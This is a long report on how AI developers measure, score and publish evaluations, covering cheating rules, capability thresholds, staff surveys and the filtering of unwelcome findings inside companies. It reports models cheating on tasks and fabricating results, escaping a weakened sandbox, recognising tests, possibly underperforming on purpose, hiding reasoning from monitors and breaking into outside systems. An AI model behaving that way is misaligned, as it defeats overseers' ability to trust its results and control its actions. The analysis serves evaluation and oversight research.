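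The rule for scoring cheating can decide which of two models ranks higher. In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, one model solves 50 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20, while another solves 60 and never cheats. The first model leads 80 to 60 if cheating counts as success, but trails 50 to 60 if it counts as failure.

| Treatment of cheating | Model that cheats | Honest model |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 50% | 60% |
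| Exclude | 71% | 60% |
| Count as success | 80% | 60% |

Counting a cheated task as a failure makes sense because a customer who needs working software gets nothing from it. But the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so this rule can understate its ability. Excluding cheated attempts avoids assuming either that the model could have solved the task or that it couldn't, but it throws away data, and METR lost all its data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

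The Decoder points out that the choice also determines whether Sol ranks somewhat behind or far ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR had earlier estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or more, which makes any estimate in that range unstable.

Developers also have different interests in the rule. In December 2026, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported on tests by the security company Gray Swan that measured how often models pursue a high score instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Anthropic models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios and may differ on ordinary benchmarks. If models differ even half as much elsewhere, a strict rule will lower some companies' scores by many points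 and others' by almost none, and each company could defend the rule that suits it.

METR published all three estimates even though it was not fully independent. As with METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. R&D World reports that OpenAI also disclosed some of the problem itself, acknowledging cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the system card for GPT-5.6.

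### Measuring correctly and choosing favourably

When outsiders have repeated a developer's test under similar conditions, they have mostly got similar scores. Developers' scores in Epoch AI's data are probably inflated by about a point on average, and almost certainly by less than four. The choice of prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points, and the choice of harness raised Astra's by 37 points. Bias therefore enters mainly through what developers decide to measure and show, much as drug companies distorted the evidence most by leaving trials unpublished.

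There is good evidence of honest measurement only for scores that someone has checked. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2% of nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark had a score from only one party. Only eight of the 40 technical reports in *The novelty exposed* included any third-party evaluation. Most independent tests are of famous models and popular benchmarks. Developers know this, so they have more reason to be careful with those scores than with scores on an internal benchmark that nobody else can run.

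The people who measure a score often don't decide how it is used. At OpenAI, according to Forlini, different research teams calculate the scores and pass them to a central team for publication. A researcher can run a test well and report the result accurately to her colleagues, and her score can still be published beside a rival's score from a different harness. Building a harness that triples a score takes considerable skill, but someone without that skill can put the result in the wrong row of a table.

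## How AI developers report tests for dangerous capabilities and behaviour

A developer has reason to hope for low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer with a deadline can get a reassuring result without cheating, just by no longer improving the harness (the software that runs the model through the test).

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in Mint's 2024 article *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, companies in a race can easily use motivated reasoning to justify cutting their tests a little short. At the time, no binding American rule required them to test.

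Developers also test a model's behaviour, meaning what it tends to do. A model that can break out of its test environment may never try, or it may try whenever a task is hard. A low rate of bad behaviour is reassuring, as is a low score for a dangerous skill, but a weak test can produce either.

### From a score to "below the threshold"

Large developers have safety policies with thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A system card usually concludes that the new model is below a given threshold. To get from a test score to that conclusion, the developer has to show several things:

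1. The test measures an ability that someone would need in order to cause the harm.
2. The score is close to the most the model can do with the tools and attempts that a determined user would have.
3. A dangerous model would have scored higher, which usually requires a comparison with human experts.
4. Some higher score would have led the company to a different conclusion, and the company can say roughly what it is.

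Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety tests like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. The score gives only the measurement. Even a careful test may not support a broad claim, since a model can behave differently outside the test, as Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research notes in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

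A low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have scored higher. Suppose a harmless model gets a low score 95% of the time, while a dangerous model gets one 10% of the time with thorough testers and 60% of the time with hurried testers. A low score favours "harmless" by a likelihood ratio of 9.5 if the testers were thorough and about 1.6 if they were hurried. A reader who starts at even odds should then be 90% confident that the model is harmless if the testing was thorough, but only 61% confident if it was hurried. The published score is the same either way, so the reader also needs to know how thorough the testers were.

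### Reassuring scores from weak tests

In 2025, critics complained that AI developers' reports mostly did not support the developers' conclusions about danger. One example was OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described one test as close to its ceiling, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It did not explain why such strong results meant that the model fell just short of that ability, or what result would have shown that it had the ability.

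Other examples involved weak elicitation. Meta reported low scores on some tests of hacking ability. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model did not have dangerous hacking skills, but its tests had not shown this.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and the previous model scored 0.21. METR had already obtained a score of 0.51 from that previous model. The gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

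A model's score also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. For example, a model that solves a task in 15% of independent attempts has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten, which is enough for someone who can recognise a working answer.

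The critics picked these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how common such problems were.

### Scoring the reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, such as whether a report gives the number of questions, describes how testers elicited the model's capabilities, compares the model with people and states what would change the conclusion. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then vouches for it in the report.

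STREAM measures how clearly a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could describe a useless test perfectly, but full reporting would at least let outside experts notice that it was useless. It would also reveal when a developer has published scores only for a model with its safeguards switched on, a practice that McCaslin and colleagues mention. Such a model looks less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way around the safeguards.

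*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. For most tests, two researchers each scored every criterion on their own, and then all three settled the disagreements. The researchers also invited the companies to object.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
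|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long answers on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | The best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The two best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. Between them, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, so each company could have improved a good deal by copying the others. No report met the other seven. In particular, none gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test, or whether any score would have changed the company's conclusion.

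Some omissions hid important information. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

The format of a test can also hide progress. On a virology test that required choosing one correct answer, o3 and OpenAI's earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have had a ceiling near 59%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI's choice of format looks honest, though the result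 happened to be reassuring. On another test, OpenAI made the questions harder and explained the change clearly.

These results cover three reports from 2025, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time. All three researchers had also helped write the standard, and they accept that reasonable people could score some criteria differently.

### Thresholds in late 2026

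Anthropic now publishes far more evidence, but it can still be unclear what result would change its conclusion. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

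In a test of Mythos 5.2, released in November, people worked on research scenarios with the model's help, and graders assessed their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below the threshold but objects that Anthropic does not state what higher number would have put it above. If a company judges each model as a small step from the last, its models could cross a threshold without any single step seeming important.

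Numerical thresholds also leave room for judgement. Anthropic has one for AI research, and stated that internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not double the company's rate of progress. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28), with 32 of 100 repeated calculations giving 2 or more. The estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability.

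He calls Anthropic's reasoning "motivated grasping at straws". That is too strong, because METR's best estimate was below 2. But if the two models are similar, a roughly one-in-three chance is too high for Anthropic to confidently rule out a doubling. The dispute is about the burden of proof. A model with an estimate of 1.88 passes if critics must show that it is above the threshold, but fails if the developer must show that it is below. A developer that doesn't state who has the burden of proof can choose the easier standard after seeing the result.

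Anthropic updated a filing for investors the day after the release and, according to thezvi, stated there that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, because the policy covers both observed and expected acceleration.

"Twice as fast" can mean several things. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding tools had more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Doubling each researcher's output does not necessarily double the company's overall progress, which also depends on computing power.

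### Asking sixteen colleagues

Sometimes a developer's main evidence is the opinion of its own staff. In a Risk Report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which it also reported in the model's system card.

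According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result if all 16 employees surveyed had put the chance at 40%. The respondents were presumably well qualified to judge the model, but the answer options were too coarse to record their judgement precisely.

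Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic sent those five follow-up messages and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

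METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure. But following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even without pressure. Suppose that four of 16 people think a model meets a threshold and the other 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then give the worrying answer, that the model meets the threshold, but three of them do so by mistake. If the company questions only those six, it corrects the three mistakes and ends with a count of three. It misses the fourth person who thinks the model meets the threshold, because that person gave the reassuring answer by mistake. Questioning all 16 would give the correct count of four.

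The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Other errors probably made the model look more dangerous than it is, because employees may have overrated their AI tools. METR (2026) reports that people in earlier research overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's main complaint is therefore that the survey was weak evidence in either direction.

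METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use. It added that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

### Models as judges, and models that notice tests

Anthropic has also used its own models, as it disclosed, to judge how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The index it published in September 2026 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, since a high figure may impress investors but also suggests that the research threshold is close.

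A model that rates its own work, or the work of a closely related model, may miss errors because it shares the weaknesses that caused them. More ratings from the same model would not fix this, so people would have to check a sample. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may catch mistakes that the staff missed, but it can't replace an independent reader.

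A model can also distort a test's results by recognising that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. Most of the 1,800 or more tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

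cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. In a separate set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's awareness of a test had influenced a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

A rough calculation shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose that a model never escapes when it suspects a test. If the same percentages apply in the sandbox, Mythos 5.2 would escape in 3.1 / 0.57, or 5.4%, of the scenarios it took to be real, still far below the 32% for Mythos 5.1. But if it recognised 90% of the sandbox scenarios as tests, its rate in the others would be 31%, and most of the improvement would disappear. Suspicion could also make escapes more likely, if a model that recognises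 a test decides that escaping is the intended solution.

The same problem affects tests of ability. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges a model might deliberately underperform on a test for dangerous skills. Testers could then get a misleadingly low score even with an excellent harness.

### Anthropic's advice on safety tests

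Days after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which gives advice on how to design, run and report tests of behaviour. It explains that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", the company means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic's priorities are to define what a test should measure before running it, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty. The company also recommends documenting test settings so that others can reproduce the result, and testing long conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually.

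Anthropic warns against measuring safety only by refusals. A model that refuses every conversation about suicide would score perfectly on such a test while failing people who need help. Testers should also count how often a model refuses harmless requests.

This is good advice, and it applies to some of Anthropic's own practices. For example, checking AI graders against people would make its research index more credible. But a company can define in advance what to measure without committing to a result that would change its decision, and none of the three 2025 reports specified such a result.

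Anthropic also says that it has temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, because of its own incidents. Tests without internet access are safer, but they may be less realistic and easier for a model to recognise as tests.

### Why developers publish bad news

Developers have also published information that seems to go against their interests. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how their models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic then raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned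 models from "very low" to "low".

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the same blogger, thezvi, though a critic, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, provided that it was not leaving out the worst. METR's outside review could not find incidents that Anthropic had omitted, because Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied on the report alone.

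A disclosure is evidence of candour only if a less candid company would have kept quiet. By that standard, the disclosures of the break-ins are weak evidence. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, had announced the attack before OpenAI established that its agents were responsible. Anthropic disclosed its own cases two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when other people had good reason to start looking for such cases.

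Classing Astra as Critical is ambiguous for a different reason. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking can also serve as advertising, and OpenAI was promoting Astra's skill in cybersecurity at the time. Shelving GPT-6.1 is better evidence that OpenAI acts on unwelcome results, because a model that exceeds its authorised limits is much harder to advertise and delaying a product costs money. However, the news came from a newspaper, so it is not strong evidence that OpenAI volunteers such results.

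Developers can also disclose an incident fully and then play down its significance. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats Nathan Calvin's criticism of a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress about its models' break-ins. The company attributed the break-ins to a misconfigured test "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin by listing costly decisions the company had made, and remarked that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

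A pattern of decisions might reveal a company's motive, though Amodei is right that a single decision rarely does. If outside pressure is the main cause of disclosures, they should cluster after outsiders have found something and become rarer when regulators and journalists lose interest. A company that mainly wants to seem powerful should publicise impressive dangers and say less about embarrassing failures, such as broken tests or safeguards that don't work. If a company is candid, an outsider with access to its records should find few serious incidents missing from its reports, and those should be no more embarrassing than the ones it reported.

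Checking this requires access to findings that a company chose not to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Such a team could compare the company's internal findings with its published reports, much as Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of antidepressant trials with journal articles about those trials.

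## What happens inside AI companies to unwelcome findings

An unwelcome test result usually has to pass through several people before it can delay a release or appear in a system card. A tester tells a team leader, who summarises the result for a head of department, who mentions it to the executives. The final report can mislead even if nobody says anything false, because each person decides what to pass on and how to describe it.

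### Four honest managers

If a warning has to get past four managers and each passes it on with probability 0.8, the chance that it reaches the executives is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Each manager could fairly claim to pass on most warnings, even though more than half never reach the executives.

Managers have to leave things out, since executives can't read every test result. Executives get a biased picture when favourable findings are more likely to reach them than unfavourable ones. The next table uses made-up numbers for 100 findings, half of them favourable.

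| Findings | Reported by testers | Chance that each manager passes one on | Number reaching the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 50 | 95% | 41 |
| Unfavourable | 50 | 80% | 20 |

The executives hear twice as much good news as bad, although the testers found equal amounts of each.

Managers can also soften a warning as they pass it on. Imagine that a tester rates a problem's seriousness at 8 out of 10, and each of four managers in turn makes it sound 10% less serious to avoid seeming alarmist. The executives then hear about a problem rated 5.2, though no manager lowered the rating by more than a point. If the company delays releases only for problems rated 6 or more, it will go ahead with this one. This can happen in one afternoon of meetings, whereas the auditor in the example of moral seduction took years to drift as far.

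Employees may also own shares in the company, which gives them a personal reason to want a release. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. An employee with $1 million in shares would lose $50,000 if a delay cut the share price by 5%. A disaster caused by an unsafe model would cost the same employee far more, so owning shares isn't always a reason to want a release. But the employee would lose money from a delay immediately, and the disaster might never happen.

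### The over-agreeable update of GPT-4o

OpenAI itself described the best-documented case. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and started withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. But some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy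 test in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease, but released it because users seemed to like it. It later admitted this was "the wrong call".

The testers' warning reached the people making the decision, but they gave it too little weight. They relied on A/B tests that were badly suited to detecting this problem. As part of the update, OpenAI had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B tests used the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval should do well on them whether or not it was good for users.

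Bayes' rule shows how little the favourable numbers should have counted. Suppose 80% of over-agreeable updates and 70% of sound ones do well in A/B tests, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of over-agreeable updates and 20% of sound ones. Someone who starts out 20% sure that an update is over-agreeable should be 22% sure after seeing good A/B results, and 46% sure after also hearing that the testers are uneasy.

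These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be less favourable to the testers. OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt that way about every update, their unease was no help in telling bad updates from good ones, and the company was right to discount it.

It is also unclear whether the wish to release the update affected the decision, because engineers often trust measurements over impressions even when they have no stake in the result. A case with poor measurements and enthusiastic testers would be more revealing. If OpenAI sided with the testers in that case, it would seem to trust whichever evidence favoured a release.

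OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the only evidence is qualitative, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give hands-on testing more weight. The account is unusually frank, but OpenAI published it after users had noticed the fault.

### Less time and fewer resources for testing

A short deadline can prevent testers from discovering an unwelcome finding. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety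 testing* (2025). When another journalist asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety policy.

Testers could be much more likely to miss rare faults when they have less time. If they have a 2% chance of finding a particular fault on any given day, they have a 97% chance of finding it in 180 days but only a 13% chance in seven. If they miss it, they could truthfully report that they found no such fault after either period.

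The number of days spent testing is only a rough measure of effort. By 2025, OpenAI could reuse tests built for earlier models, and software could run many of them quickly. The Financial Times's sources said that testing had become less thorough as well as shorter, but they were anonymous, and OpenAI published no figures that would show whether they were right.

Safety researchers can also run short of computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in 2024 and complained that the team had been "struggling for compute". According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. The company then closed the team and spread its work across other research groups.

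OpenAI similarly broke up its preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed severe risks, in the summer of 2026. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian news agency's summary of another Financial Times report, reports that specialists in areas such as biology and cybersecurity moved to existing teams. They may now work more closely with the engineers who can fix a problem, but no single team is responsible for assessing the combined risks and reporting them to executives.

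### Complaints from people who wrote and published the findings

Employees outside research can influence what the public learns. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance research team in 2024, complained to Fortune (2024) that the company's lobbying staff influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. He also said that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo's complaint is general, so outsiders can't check it by comparing a draft with the published version.

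David Robinson would have been in a good position to make that comparison. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw those for 12 major model launches before he resigned in autumn 2026. He then argued in an essay for The Atlantic, described in Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it hurried from one launch to the next. He objected to the company's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him blaming a culture of "unimpeded optimism".

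OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. In both news reports, Robinson criticizes haste and overconfidence but does not accuse anyone of changing a result. That is mild evidence against crude falsification of the safety reports, though an author would not necessarily know about findings that never reached him.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days before the essay appeared, which supports the company's reply. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reportedly said the model had done poorly on tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions and had been more deceptive. This unwelcome finding reached top executives, but it came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when they had unusually strong reasons to listen.

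### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records. All three said the reasons OpenAI gave them were pretexts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, sets out their accounts.

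| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Nobody gave him details or put anything in writing |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access from earlier work and could not get the IT staff to remove it |

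Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, according to the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In the full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. It told NPR that each researcher had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. It gave no further details, and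 METR declined to comment.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. He sympathises with the researchers but accepts that OpenAI could have good legal and practical reasons for keeping the details private.

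Both sides could be partly right. Researchers who work closely with outsiders may well break a rule about sensitive information, and a company may enforce that rule more strictly against its critics. Selective enforcement would be as hard to detect as a tester's habit of checking only the disappointing scores, because each dismissal could be justified on its own. To detect it, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules.

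The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI's reasons were good, because colleagues who don't know the reasons have to guess what is safe to say. The researchers feared this effect and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside organisations. In the example with four managers, if each manager's chance of passing on a warning fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the share of warnings reaching the top would fall from 41% to 24%.

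### Warnings about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported on the news site Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Her article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. Sources told her that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

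Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and staff feared the executives would put profits before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed the sources' description of the tests.

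The report gives no test results, so readers can't judge how often the models misbehaved or how hard the tests were. Its two dozen sources are a small, self-selected group, and some may have been repeating the same internal discussion. According to KJZZ, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for slower development, which suggests that the concern extends beyond these sources. But signing the letter does not imply that anyone had suppressed a finding.

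The executives seem to have heard the warnings. Mills notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development, and that Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. If so, the dispute is mainly about what the companies should do with findings their executives already know about.

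Politicians soon asked to hear the evidence directly. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said that the public deserved to hear from the employees themselves. It adds that Anthropic's newly public shares fell below their initial price in early trading that day. The fall may have been unrelated to the article, but employees who own shares have reason to worry that a public warning will cost them money.

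### Why press reports can't give a rate

These cases show that AI companies can give favourable numbers more weight than experts' doubts, and that employees sometimes think their company is ignoring them. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI companies change, soften or drop their testers' findings.

Counting press reports would not show how often companies bury unwelcome findings. If one company buried 5% of its 1,000 unwelcome findings and its staff felt free to talk, 10% of the buried findings might reach the press. If another company buried 50% of its 1,000 but its staff were afraid to talk, only 1% might. Newspapers would then report five cases at each company, although the second had buried ten times as many findings.

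Fear keeps some employees quiet. In 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of using restrictive agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) reports that several current employees supported their open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. Kokotajlo, who helped organise the letter, said he had given up his shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise it later. Few people will make that sacrifice, so many complaints probably never become public.

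Other pressures skew press reports toward cases that are worse than average. An employee whose warning led to a quiet fix has little reason to contact a reporter, and a reporter is unlikely to write about a manager who passed on a result accurately. Some public complaints are also too vague to count as evidence about any particular finding. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. He may have been referring to managers suppressing a test result or to an ordinary difficulty of working life.

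## Which safeguards make experts' reports more accurate

In a two-year randomised experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how often pollution auditors reported false findings and whether a reform helped (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their study is the strongest field evidence here on how to get accurate reports from experts whose clients want a particular answer, although nobody has measured how often AI companies hide unwelcome findings.

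### Auditors who worked for the polluters

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the old system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the regulator.

The rules looked strict on paper. Each audit team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. The regulator could also punish factories, and in the year before the experiment it cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them.

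Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. This gap suggests that some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places, to find out what the auditors should have reported. The auditors' and engineers' readings differed most for air pollution. Auditors put 7% of factories above the legal limit for suspended particles (dust and soot), while the engineers put 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

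The auditors probably produced that cluster by inventing readings that would pass without looking suspiciously good. If factories had instead cleaned up just enough to pass, the engineers would have found the same cluster. The auditors even made some clean factories look dirtier than they were, perhaps because writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low reading.

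### A different employer for the auditors

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
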